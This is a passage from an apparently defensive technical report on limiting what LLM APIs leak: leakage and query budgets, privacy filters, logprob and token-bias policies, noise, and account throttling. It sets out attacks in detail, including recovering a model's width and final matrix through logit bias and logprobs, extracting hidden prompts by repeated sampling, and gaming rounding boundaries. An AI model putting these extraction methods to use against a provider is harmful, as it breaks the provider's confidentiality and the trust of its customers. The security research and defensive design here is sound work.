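The leakage budget does not reset each day, because the attacker keeps the information from earlier queries. Closing the account, deleting its conversations or moving to a new model doesn't restore the budget either. A new model only changes how many bits each later query leaks. If an attacker has used 1,000 queries at 0.01 bits each, 10 of the 30 bits are gone. If the new model leaks 0.02 bits per query, the remaining 20 bits allow another 1,000 queries, before any safety factor.

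Changing the secret restores the full query budget if the old value reveals nothing about the new one. Rewording a system prompt doesn't restore the budget if the attacker wants the discount rule and that rule stays the same. Neither does increasing an access code by one each month, because an attacker can predict the new code from the old one.

Replacing only some of the details may not restore any of the budget. Suppose the attacker may have learned three of the 30 details, and the provider replaces ten. The provider doesn't know which three the attacker has, and all three could be among the 20 it didn't change. To be safe, it has to keep counting all 30 bits against the budget. It can lower that count only when fewer than three of the old details remain.

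If the provider changes the secret on a schedule, the query budget becomes a rate limit. With a budget of 1,000 queries and a new secret every 30 days, an account can send 33 queries a day indefinitely. This works for access codes and hidden test questions, but not for memorised text or business facts that the provider can't change. Some secrets also expire, such as a sale price, which doesn't need protection after the sale.

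### What differential privacy does when the budget is spent

Privacy researchers have used budgets like this for years. In differential privacy, a query of strength λ changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda}$ when someone adds or removes one person's record. The strengths add up. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a system for measuring advertising, includes the simplest kind of privacy filter, which halts the next query if

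$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k + \lambda_{k+1} > \lambda_{\text{total}}$$

If the total allowed is 1 and each query uses 0.1, the filter allows ten queries and refuses the eleventh. Someone who started out 50% sure that a person is in the data can then be at most 73% sure, whatever the replies were. This guarantee is stronger than a cap on average leakage, which could still allow a rare reply that reveals everything.

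*DDUO* (2021), a tool for checking that programs meet a privacy guarantee, distinguishes filters, which enforce a limit on privacy loss, from odometers, which only report the loss so far. Both ideas come from Rogers and colleagues. Letting people choose each query after seeing the earlier replies doesn't reduce the budget when losses are simply added up, but it does under tighter methods of accounting.

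The choice of accounting method can affect the query limit as much as a safety factor does. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) compares two filters that use Gaussian differential privacy, which measures privacy loss against bell-curve noise. One converts each query's privacy loss separately. The other calculates the largest budget that could remain after each query, and in the long run it allows π/2 times as many queries, or about 57% more, from the same starting budget.

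An odometer can also count what the replies have actually revealed, instead of the most they might have. The one in *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) compares how probable all the replies so far would be under the most favourable value of the secret and under the least favourable:

$$\lambda_{\text{so far}} = \ln\frac{\max_x \prod_i p_i(z_i\mid x)}{\min_{x} \prod_i p_i(z_i\mid x)}$$

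For a yes/no secret, this is the size of the running total that an attacker keeps in Wald's sequential test. It can fall, because a reply pointing to one answer cancels an earlier reply pointing to the other. A provider with access to the model's probabilities could keep the same total for each account. With hints that are right 55% of the time, it could stop an account as soon as the replies pointing to one answer outnumbered those pointing to the other by five. This would take about 23 queries on average and leave the attacker 73% sure of the secret.

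Before accepting a query, however, the privacy filter needs a guaranteed limit on what the next reply can reveal. Differential privacy provides one by adding a known amount of noise to every answer. A chatbot has no comparable guarantee, because its next reply might be the entire system prompt. A leakage budget therefore adds up estimates instead of the proven limits a privacy filter requires, which is the main reason a provider can't simply adopt one of these filters.

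API providers can more easily copy what these systems do when the budget runs out. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft web standard that uses *Cookie Monster*'s accounting. The browser stores which adverts its user has seen, and advertisers ask it for encrypted reports on which adverts preceded a purchase. When the budget runs out, the browser sends a null report, which doesn't depend on the user's data and so reveals nothing more about it.

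A chatbot can do the same if the provider takes the secret out of the system prompt for that account. The customer still gets answers about opening hours and delivery, and no reply can leak a discount rule that the model no longer has. Refusing all further queries is cruder but also safe. Shortening replies or removing logprobs isn't enough once the cap is reached, because any further leakage exceeds it. Those measures have to come earlier, while some of the budget remains. If 10 bits are left, cutting leakage from 0.01 to 0.001 bits per query raises the number of remaining queries from 1,000 to 10,000.

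*Cookie Monster* also gives each period of data, such as a week, its own budget. A new week's budget covers only that week's data and does not replenish the budgets for earlier weeks.

### Whose queries count

A budget needs a rule about which queries to add together. For example, a company might host chatbots for 40 shops, each with its own secret and a budget of 1,000 queries. One of the company's customers, a price-comparison firm, sends 100 queries a month to every shop. The average shop receives 20,000 queries a month in total.

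| What the provider counts | Effect on the price-comparison firm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All queries from one account | Runs out in about a week, after 25 queries to each shop | Stops people who have learned almost nothing about any one secret |
| One account's queries to one shop | Runs out after ten months | Misses attackers who pool what they learn |
| Everyone's queries to one shop | Runs out in a day and a half, along with every other customer | Assumes that all customers share their replies |

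If every query counts equally toward the limit, counting per account and per shop is the only workable choice of the three. Only counting everyone's queries together still limits an attacker with several accounts, but with equal weighting it would shut down the chatbot almost immediately.

Deducting a different amount for each type of query makes a shared budget more realistic. If ordinary questions leak at most 0.0001 bits each, a month of them uses up to 2 bits. With 30 bits and a safety factor of 3, the shared budget is 10 bits, which would cover five months of ordinary questions, or one month of them plus 800 queries of the most revealing type. But it is hard to prove that ordinary questions leak so little. Estimating a leak of 0.0001 bits with a standard error of half that size takes about 115,000 replies, even when the leak is calculated directly from the model's probabilities. The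 provider also has to sort queries correctly when attackers are trying to make theirs look ordinary.

Tholoniat and colleagues faced a similar choice. The draft standard gave each advertiser a separate budget, and they prove that an advertiser can learn more than its budget allows even if no advertisers cooperate. This happens because one advertiser's results influence which adverts people see next, and those adverts become part of another advertiser's data. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. They argue for a single budget shared by all advertisers.

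A chatbot's secret doesn't normally change in response to what customers learn, so that flaw doesn't carry over. But any website can draw on the shared budget, so someone could set up fake sites to use it all and leave honest advertisers with nothing. A shop's chatbot would have the same problem, because anyone could send it 1,000 queries and shut it for everybody.

Their remedy is to limit how much of the budget each site can use and how many sites a single user action can involve. The damage an attacker can do then depends on how much real activity they can attract, however many fake sites they own. The draft standard has adopted this design. A chatbot provider could similarly limit each account to 50 of the 1,000 shared queries. Exhausting the budget would then take 20 accounts, which only helps if accounts are hard to create. The limit would also cut off the price-comparison firm after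 two weeks, so heavy users would need a way to apply for a larger share.

### Information censorship and its cost

A provider can limit what each reply may reveal instead of counting queries. Glukhov, Han and colleagues propose this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) for dangerous knowledge, which an attacker might piece together from individually harmless replies. In their tests, a typical attack used six queries, so a budget in the hundreds would not have stopped it.

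They count only what the attacker learns about harmful answers. If the attacker's belief in answer *a* is $p(a)$ beforehand and $p(a\mid h)$ after a set of replies *h*, the leakage is

$$\sum_{a\in\text{harmful}} p(a\mid h)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(a)}$$

If the replies raise an attacker's belief in the one correct answer from 25% to 90%, the leakage is 1.66 bits. Ordinary mutual information would also count as leakage any replies that convince the attacker of a harmless wrong answer, but this measure doesn't.

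A service satisfies information censorship if the average leakage from *k* queries stays below a fixed bound for every attacker in a specified class and every choice of queries. Since nobody can check every combination, Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on total leakage based on the leakage from a single query. If each query leaks at most β bits, *k* queries leak at most *k*β bits plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. The theorem covers queries the attacker fixes in advance.

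That extra term can account for the whole leak. Suppose one reply contains a random key and another contains the answer scrambled with that key. An attacker needs both replies to learn anything about the answer, and with both can recover it completely. The term is zero if the replies are independent given the true answer. A provider that multiplies 3,000 queries by 0.01 bits is assuming this independence, unless its 0.01 figure already accounts for an attacker who has seen earlier replies.

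To show that censorship is possible, they borrow a method called randomised response, which survey researchers use to protect people's answers. The service returns the model's reply with probability *t* and otherwise sends a safe string, such as a blank. The right setting is

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\beta}{\text{worst-case leakage of one reply}},\,1\right)$$

If the worst reply leaks 0.05 bits and the cap is 0.01 bits, the service should answer a fraction *t* = 0.01/0.05 of queries, or one in five. Wherever the provider applies this method, the service is on average exactly *t* times as useful to honest users as before, which is 20% in this example.

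Randomised response is not worth adding to an existing query budget. Over 3,000 queries, it returns about 600 real replies, which leak up to 30 bits in total. A plain budget of 600 queries has the same leakage limit and spares customers the 2,400 blank replies. If there is no budget, an attacker can make up for the blanks by sending five times as many queries.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an honest user can learn from a reply under any censorship method. The limit is the sum of β, the uncertainty about the answer to the user's question that would remain if the harmful answer were known, and whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers. If a student asks exactly the question that an attacker wants answered, the second term is zero, so censorship restricts the student as much as the attacker. For an unrelated question, such as one about the French Revolution,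 the second term equals the user's entire uncertainty, so the limit has no effect.

The proof supports their claim that the trade-off is inevitable, but only where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. It doesn't establish how large that overlap is in ordinary use. A shop's discount rule probably overlaps very little with what its customers need to know, so removing it from the prompt would barely reduce the model's usefulness. Useful and dangerous knowledge of chemistry are much harder to separate.

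### Building the counters

PayPal already sets budgets for language model use, though in dollars. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that connects the company's staff and applications to more than 100 models. Over 12,000 developers use the gateway, which handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day.

The gateway keeps a spending counter for each combination of person, model and daily, weekly or monthly window. A budget rule specifies a group of people, a set of models, a window, a threshold and the actions to take. To apply a rule, the gateway adds up the relevant counters and divides the total by the threshold. A new rule therefore covers money already spent in the current window, and PayPal doesn't have to convert old records.

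A rule can take four main actions. It can email the user a warning, typically at 90% of the allowance, and show a message in the user's tools. It can also pause requests for a set number of hours, at most once per window, or block them until the window ends, typically at 100%. A block applies only to the models the rule covers, so someone who has used up the budget for an expensive model can keep working with a cheaper one. For leakage, the equivalent would be to block one chatbot and leave the account's others open.

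Two features would need to change for a leakage budget. The first is the time window. PayPal's blocks clear automatically when a new day, week or month begins, which suits money but not secrets. A leakage counter should reset only when the secret changes.

The other is the price. PayPal records the cost of each request at the time, and a later price change affects only later requests. A leakage estimate can turn out to have been wrong all along, so the provider should store the number of queries of each type and multiply by its latest estimates:

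$$\text{share used} = \frac{s}{L}\sum_q n_q I_q$$

where $n_q$ is the number of queries of type *q* since the secret last changed, and $I_q$ is the current upper estimate for that type. Suppose an account has sent 5,000 ordinary questions at 0.0001 bits and 400 probing ones at 0.01. With *L* at 30 bits and a safety factor of 3, it has used 4.5 of its 10 bits, or 45%. If testers then discover that the probing type leaks 0.03 bits, the share jumps to 125%, and the account is over its budget without having sent anything new.

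PayPal starts new limits in shadow mode, in which the gateway calculates who would have hit the limit but blocks nobody. Before enforcing a leakage budget, a provider could use this mode to count how many honest customers would hit a limit of 1,000. PayPal also lets business units request higher caps, within centrally set limits, and nobody can approve their own request. A provider could handle heavy users the same way, but an exception to a leakage budget means accepting a larger possible loss, so whoever is responsible for the secret should approve it.

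The design has an advantage over a public API because the people it counts are employees who sign in with a company identity. Its personal budgets don't cover traffic from applications, which the gateway attributes to the application rather than to its individual customers. As with OpenAI's limits, a shop's developer would have to count each customer's queries.

Sasidharan and colleagues also report a fault that would matter more for a leakage budget than for a spending budget. Their first version sent usage records through an in-memory queue and silently lost some of them, for example when a user disconnected before the reply had finished. With a leakage budget, an attacker could have read most of a reply and then disconnected without the query being counted. PayPal now takes the record from the proxy's access log, which includes interrupted and rejected requests. If the gateway can't evaluate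 a spending rule that is in force, it refuses the request.

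## Deciding whether to return token probabilities

A provider that hides logprobs makes its model's probabilities more expensive to learn, but it doesn't make them secret. Anyone can send the same request many times and count the answers. If a token has probability *p*, estimating it this way with a standard error of *s* takes

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

replies. For a probability of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.001, that is 90,000 replies. One logprob gives the same figure at once, and to more decimal places.

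Those 90,000 replies may cost less than a provider expects, because each needs to be only one token long. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives cost estimates that work out at about $0.000005 for each such call to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, or 45 cents for the whole set. The attacker may need only 704 requests, because one request can ask for up to 128 replies, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions API. A provider that offers this option should count each reply, not just each request, against a query budget.

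Exact probabilities help an attacker most when a secret shifts them only slightly. In the earlier example of a weak hint, a word appears 55% of the time if a hidden rule exists and 45% if it doesn't. An attacker needs about 225 text replies to tell which is true. With logprobs, an attacker who knows those two percentages needs only one reply, which leaks a full bit instead of 0.0072 bits. Few attackers would know the percentages, since they would need the same model and a close copy of the prompt to find them. But anyone can rent the model behind a chatbot built on a public API, so a provider shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing the percentages.

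Logprobs can also reveal information unrelated to the question. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict various attributes from a model's logits. The probes were less accurate when given only the 20 highest logits, about what some APIs return, but they still beat chance on many attributes that the query hadn't asked about. As few as 100 data points were enough. A probe can beat chance and still be only slightly better than guessing, like the 55% hint, and probes need labelled examples to train on. Still, a 300-token reply with top-20 logprobs contains 6,000 probabilities, and a provider can't check all of them for what they might reveal.

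### Why logits expose the model itself

Whatever the prompt, logits carry information about the model's parameters. A language model ends its calculation for each token with a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector, *h*, by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get the logits:

$$\ell = W h$$

The matrix stays the same while the hidden vector changes with each prompt. The matrix has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's width and is usually far smaller than *v*.

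Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the width is 1, and the matrix is (1, 2, −1). A hidden value of 3 gives the logits (3, 6, −3), and a hidden value of 0.5 gives (0.5, 1, −0.5). All of this model's outputs lie on a single line in the three-dimensional space of logits, so someone who knows the line can work out all three logits from one of them.

The same holds in more dimensions. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, every list of 100,000 logits it produces lies in a 4,096-dimensional space. Returning logprobs instead of logits doesn't help much, because it hides only a constant added to every logit.

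Enough full outputs therefore reveal the width, which is the number of independent directions among them. Models with the same width tend to be of similar size, so this tells a competitor roughly how large the model is. The outputs also reveal the matrix, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*,

$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h)$$

so nobody can tell *W* from *WG* by looking at outputs. At the sizes above, the matrix holds about 410 million numbers, which would be 6% of a model with 7 billion parameters. A copy of it can't write a word without the layers that produce the hidden vector.

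A list of 20 logprobs covers far too little of the vocabulary to expose all this. The 2024 results also depended on logit bias (or token bias), a setting that lets customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use it to ban words or limit replies to a fixed set of answers, but it can also bring tokens into the visible list that would not otherwise appear there.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

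In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this geometry to attack five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The costs are for API use at the time.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
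| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage matched the real ones with average errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, after the researchers corrected for the unknown change of coordinates. For comparison, a random matrix is off by about 0.02 on open models. The paper claims in one place that the full recovery worked on all five models, but its results table lists it as not carried out for three of them, to keep the weights secure.

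Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000, and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was an overestimate, since any corrupted output adds a spurious direction. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two. From that they inferred that the model had around 7 billion parameters, or more if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The guess is reasonable but has no public confirmation.

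The attacks were cheap but slow. Carlini and colleagues put the number of queries at under 40 million for each gpt-3.5 width and under 400 million for each final matrix. At 10,000 requests a minute, around the limit on Anthropic's highest standard tier, 40 million requests take almost three days and 400 million take about four weeks. Ordinary rate limits would therefore have given a provider time to notice the attacks if it had been looking for this kind of traffic.

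After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. Neither paper describes the changes in full. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on how slow the attack becomes without useful logprobs. OpenAI had already closed a related route in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with the echo option, which returned the probabilities of tokens in the customer's own prompt.

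It is less clear how much harm the attack could do. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this one layer and no obvious way to recover the next. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers didn't need to change their APIs, because customers gain more from checking which model they are using than competitors gain from learning its width. For a provider whose only worry is its parameters, these results are a much stronger reason to restrict token bias than to withdraw logprobs.

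### What providers return now

In the second half of 2026, whether a customer can get logprobs depends mostly on whether the model reasons before it answers.

| Service | Token probabilities | According to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reasoning off | Up to the top 20, depending on the model | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, reasoning on | None | OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* |
| Azure OpenAI, in general | Top 5 | Liu and colleagues |
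| Azure OpenAI, reasoning models | None | Microsoft |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Liu and colleagues |
| Google Gemini, in general | Top 20 | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | None | A developer on Google's forum |

Liu and colleagues compiled their list in April 2026, and parts of it are already becoming outdated. Its top-20 entry for OpenAI is for GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 23 October 2026. Among the newer models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return logprobs when reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return them because their reasoning can't be turned off, so a competitor who wants to copy OpenAI's most capable model has only text to work with.

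OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the logprob settings, along with temperature and nucleus sampling, whenever reasoning is on. It doesn't present this as a security measure, and grouping the settings together suggests that it considers them all unsuited to reasoning models. Azure's reasoning models likewise reject logprobs, token bias and several sampling settings.

OpenAI's Chat Completions reference still lists token bias, with values from −100 to 100. Its descriptions of token bias and logprobs mention no ban on using them together, though the service may enforce one. The newer Responses API offers logprobs, but OpenAI's reference lists no token bias parameter for it. A provider designing an API today could also offer logprobs without token bias and lose little.

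Few APIs seem to set separate limits on requests with logprobs. The clearest example is the daily quota described earlier, which a developer hit on an older Gemini model.

### Showing less

A provider can return a logprob for only the token that the model chose, which is a middle option between returning none and returning the top 20. In the earlier headline example, the label "Sports" has a probability of 1.39%, so it would appear about once in 72 replies, and the attacker would then have its exact probability. Estimating that probability to within a tenth of a percentage point by counting would take about 13,700 replies. Returning only the chosen token's logprob therefore gives unlikely alternatives some protection, and customers can still see how confident the model was in its answer.

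Showing the alternatives matters more for memorised text. When a model fails to recite a passage because it ranked the correct token second at one position, a top-2 list still reveals that token. The chosen token's logprob doesn't reveal it, though an attacker may still infer from a run of very high probabilities that the model is reciting something.

A provider can also return different probabilities from the ones it samples with. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes that the company calculated its logprobs separately to hide special tokens and mask any token from outside the top 20. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this there, but the idea is sound. A provider that wants to keep both logprobs and token bias could report the probabilities from before the bias is applied, so that users can't use the bias to reveal hidden tokens.

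### Rounding and noise

Rounding limits how much information one reported probability can leak. If the API reports probabilities only as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, each one can take five values and leaks at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Both 45% and 55% round to 50%, which removes the weak hint from the logprobs.

An attacker can choose a query whose probabilities fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If a word has a probability of 61% without the hidden rule and 64% with it, an API that rounds to the nearest 25% reports 50% in the first case and 75% in the second, because the boundary is at 62.5%. A difference of three percentage points then leaks a full bit. Rounding lowers the leakage of most queries but not of the most revealing one, and a query budget has to allow for that one.

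Random noise has no such boundaries, though an attacker can average it away. Suppose the provider adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each logprob. The logprobs of 45% and 55% differ by 0.20, so to tell them apart 99% of the time an attacker needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2\times 2.33\,\sigma}{0.20}\right)^2 \approx 540\,\sigma^2$$

replies. At σ = 0.1, the reported probability is typically off by about a tenth of its value, which most customers could live with, but the attacker needs only six replies. At σ = 1 the attacker needs about 540, the same as for a majority vote on the text alone. By then a reported 30% could easily be a true 80%, and no customer would want the figure. For this kind of secret, no amount of noise both protects the provider and leaves the logprobs useful.

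If a provider derives the noise it adds to token probabilities from the request, identical requests always get identical noise, so attackers can't remove it by averaging repeated responses. They can get fresh noise by rewording the request, but this also slightly changes the true probabilities, which makes averaging less reliable.

Adding noise to outputs might also slow distillation. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* (2025) derives the minimum error of a copy trained on noisy outputs, given the amount of noise and the number of queries. For some kinds of noise, the error stays above a fixed level unless the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial, so in practice more queries don't help.

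A provider has to check whether its own alterations belong to one of those kinds. Fresh noise that averages to zero does not, if attackers can repeat their requests. Randomised rounding, one of the defences the paper names, doesn't either if it is right on average. An API that reports 43% as 40% seven times out of ten and as 50% the other three will average 43%, and about 2,100 reports give the true value to within 0.1 points. Estimating it to the same precision by counting words in the text would take 245,000 replies. Ordinary rounding leaves a permanent error in the logprobs, but the text still comes from the true probabilities, so an attacker who sends enough requests can ignore the logprobs and count words instead.

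To close that gap, the provider would have to alter the text as well. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates this by having a second model paraphrase each reply, at three strengths from light to heavy, to keep a copy from learning the original's exact distribution of words. But every paying customer gets the paraphrase too, and a competitor who wants correct answers to coding problems doesn't need that distribution. A limit on how closely a copy can match the original's probabilities therefore doesn't limit how useful the copy is.

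### Separating token bias from logprobs

The cheapest way to protect model parameters is to forbid requests that combine token bias with logprobs. Carlini and colleagues found their attack ten times cheaper with both than with token bias alone, and their detailed results show a larger gap in bits recovered per query. With top-5 logprobs, their best attack recovered four logits per query, each to 23 bits of precision, for a total of 92 bits per query. Without logprobs, their most efficient attack needed 3.7 queries to recover each logit to 18 bits, or about 5 bits per query.

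Removing token bias protects more than removing logprobs does. All of Carlini and colleagues' attacks require token bias, and as of 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. However, Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and truncation settings might also leak logits. They suggest replacing token bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses. The provider should keep that list short if it also returns top-k logprobs, because forbidding the most likely tokens makes the API return logprobs for the next most likely ones.

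A third option is to limit only the queries that use token bias. To learn the model's width, an attacker needs at least as many logits per prompt as that width. If each query returns five logits and the provider wants to hide any width up to 4,096, it can allow 819 queries with token bias for each prompt. With 20 logits per query, it can allow 204. This is one of the few query budgets in this field that rest on a proven limit instead of an estimate. However, it is awkward to run because the provider has to record every prompt and pool the records of all customers, since an attacker can divide the work among several accounts. The provider also can't base the limit on the true width without revealing it.

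Carlini and colleagues also describe how a provider can make a model look wider than it is by adding random components to the final layer that are too small to affect replies noticeably. They made the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768, look like a model of width 1,024.

### What honest users lose

Customers use logprobs mainly to find out how confident a model is. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted them as a cheap confidence signal for classification labels, for example to send doubtful cases to a person. With reasoning off, the API returned logprobs as expected, but it returned an empty list when the developer also turned on Structured Outputs, which forces replies into a fixed format. Customers who sort items into fixed categories are likely to want both logprobs and Structured Outputs.

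A provider can serve these customers without returning probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The customer registers a short list of labels, such as technology, politics, sports and art, and the API returns probabilities only for those labels. The list has to stay fixed, because a customer who could change it at will could collect probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary a few tokens at a time.

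Researchers need token probabilities to test calibration, which is whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions takes 1,000 queries if the API returns these probabilities, but up to 100,000 if it doesn't, because estimating each one to within five points takes up to 100 replies. Hiding token probabilities can therefore make an honest evaluator's traffic look like an attack.

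Withholding logprobs matters less to users when the model reasons before answering. Suppose a model concludes "yes" in seven runs out of ten and "no" in the other three, and is certain of its answer each time. The logprob of the final word would correspond to a probability of nearly 100% in every run, though the true chance of "yes" is 70%. Repeated sampling is the right way to estimate that chance, whether or not the API returns logprobs.

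Outside evaluators also lose a way of checking a provider's claims about memorised text. Hayes and colleagues' extraction measure needs probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, which OpenAI's echo option used to provide. Without those probabilities, an evaluator looking for a passage with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a reply needs 46,000 replies to be 99% sure of seeing it once. The provider can still run the calculation on its own model, but outsiders have to trust the result.

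Logprobs are also the easiest way to notice that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Suppose a change raises a word's probability from 10% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from text, at the usual 5% significance level, a customer needs about 14,700 replies from before the change and as many from after it. A few logprobs would be enough, though one might not be, since Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned one of several slightly different outputs for the same request, perhaps because the model ran on different hardware.

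Full outputs show what kind of change the provider made. If the logits change but still lie in the same space, the provider has altered either a hidden prompt or some part of the model before the final matrix. If the space changes, the final matrix has changed too. In a test by Finlayson and colleagues, an output from the small open model Pythia-70M fitted only the training checkpoint that produced it, not the ones just before and after. The same method could expose a company that sells an open model under its own name, unless the company has retrained it slightly to avoid detection.

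Attackers can also use these checks to detect when a hidden prompt has changed. A provider could instead announce changes itself. OpenAI's Chat Completions reference describes a "system fingerprint", returned with replies, that customers can use to monitor changes to the service. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the parameters, but customers have to trust OpenAI to update it.

### Choosing by target and user

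Returning logprobs can leak less than hiding them if a customer would otherwise need many samples to estimate a probability. Suppose that a reply leaks 0.01 bits as text and 0.05 bits with logprobs, and that the provider can tolerate 10 bits after its safety factor. The provider can then allow 1,000 text replies or 200 replies with logprobs. A customer who only wants text should get the 1,000 text replies. But a customer who needs a probability for each item, and would otherwise have to sample 100 replies per item, can process 10 items with text replies or 200 with logprobs. If logprobs made attacks ten times faster, as in the seven-model experiment, the provider could still allow 100 replies with logprobs, enough for 100 items.

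The risk of leakage depends as much on who receives the logprobs as on how many the API returns. A developer who wrote a chatbot's system prompt already knows it, so logprobs can't leak it to them. Logprobs can leak the prompt to the chatbot's visitors only if the developer passes them on, which is rarely necessary. A hidden prompt that the provider wrote needs protection from developers too, because logprobs could reveal it to them.

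Restricting logprobs to approved accounts lets a provider treat these groups differently. OpenAI may already have a way to do this. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user lists one error message for customers who are "not allowed to request logprobs from this model" and a separate one for reasoning models. Approval should come with a daily quota for logprob requests and a named person who answers for the account. Approval can't prevent someone from lending the account to an attacker.

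Most APIs expose several of these targets, so the provider should follow the strictest entry among those it wants to protect. In the table, "label scores" means probabilities for a short, registered list of labels, rounded to the nearest few points.

| Target | Chatbot visitors and new accounts | Established business customers | Approved evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt written by the customer | No logprobs for visitors | Top-k for the developer who wrote it | Top-k, if the developer agrees |
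| Hidden prompt written by the provider | None | Label scores, within a query budget | Top-k, within a smaller budget |
| Memorised text | None | Chosen token only | Top-k, and probabilities for text they supply |
| Refusals | None | Label scores, and none when a filter flags the request | Top-k, in a separate test service |
| Parameters | Top-k, without token bias | Top-k or token bias, never both in one request | Top-k, without token bias |
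| Capabilities | None | Label scores | Top-k, under a contract that forbids training on it |

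## Throttling accounts that look suspicious

A provider could keep a score for each account, based on how much the account's queries have probably revealed, and tighten that account's limits as the score rises. This would avoid burdening thousands of honest customers with a strict limit meant to stop a few attackers.

For a particular secret, the score can be the share of the leakage budget that the account has used. Suppose the account has *b* bits left, the most revealing query leaks *I* bits, and the provider needs *d* days to review an account. With a daily limit of

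$$r=\frac{b}{d\,I}$$

queries, the account can't exhaust its budget before a review is finished. If the budget is 10 bits, each query leaks 0.01 bits and a review takes three days, a new account can send 333 queries a day. An account that has used 7 bits can send 100, and one that has used 9 bits can send 33. If the provider recalculates the limit every day, even an account that always sends the maximum uses only a third of what remains each day, so it slows down without ever going over.

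An account's score doesn't show what its owner intends. A busy, honest customer can use up the budget, and a competitor can copy the model's coding ability without learning any secret. To throttle copying, a provider has to judge whether an account's traffic looks like an attempt to train another model.

### Scores from 2017 to 2022

The early methods protect classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Their results are of historical interest because none involved a modern language model, but a provider today must still choose between the same kinds of measurement.

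The most direct method is to train the copy that the user could have trained. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, did this for decision trees, which reach a class through a series of simple questions and end in "leaves". For each user, a monitor trains a tree on the queries and replies that the user has seen. It then sorts a set of test examples *S* with that tree and calculates how much the sorting reduces their entropy:

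$$G(T)=H(S)-\sum_{l}\frac{|S_l|}{|S|}H(S_l)$$

where $S_l$ is the group of examples that ends up in leaf *l*. The user's extraction status is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree. If the examples start with 1 bit of entropy, the owner's tree leaves 0.1 bits and the user's tree leaves 0.55, the gains are 0.9 and 0.45 bits and the status is 50%. The monitor warns the owner when the status passes a threshold that the owner chose. Kesarwani and colleagues also suggest charging more per query as the status rises.

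A version that needs less storage keeps only the smallest and largest value of each feature that the user has tried in each leaf, and estimates how much of the model's input space those ranges cover. In one test, it estimated that a single attacker had covered 28% of that space after 1,000 queries.

Training a copy of a language model for every account would cost far too much, but a provider could afford it for a few accounts it already suspects. The provider would repeat the trial-copy experiment described earlier, using the replies each account received. This would show whether those replies are useful for training, which can't be determined from the pattern of queries.

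*PRADA* (2018) examines the spacing of an account's queries. For each new query, it records the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. The distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks at the time generated artificial images at controlled distances from one another, which produced spikes in the curve. Once it has more than 100 distances, *PRADA* removes outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

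$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar x$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ come from the bell curve. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes, and *PRADA* flags the account if *W* falls below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, *PRADA* caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, it missed one attack completely until the researchers raised the threshold to 0.94. At that threshold, it also flagged many legitimate sequences of pictures like those a self-driving car would send as it approached a sign. The researchers acknowledge that *PRADA* may not suit every service.

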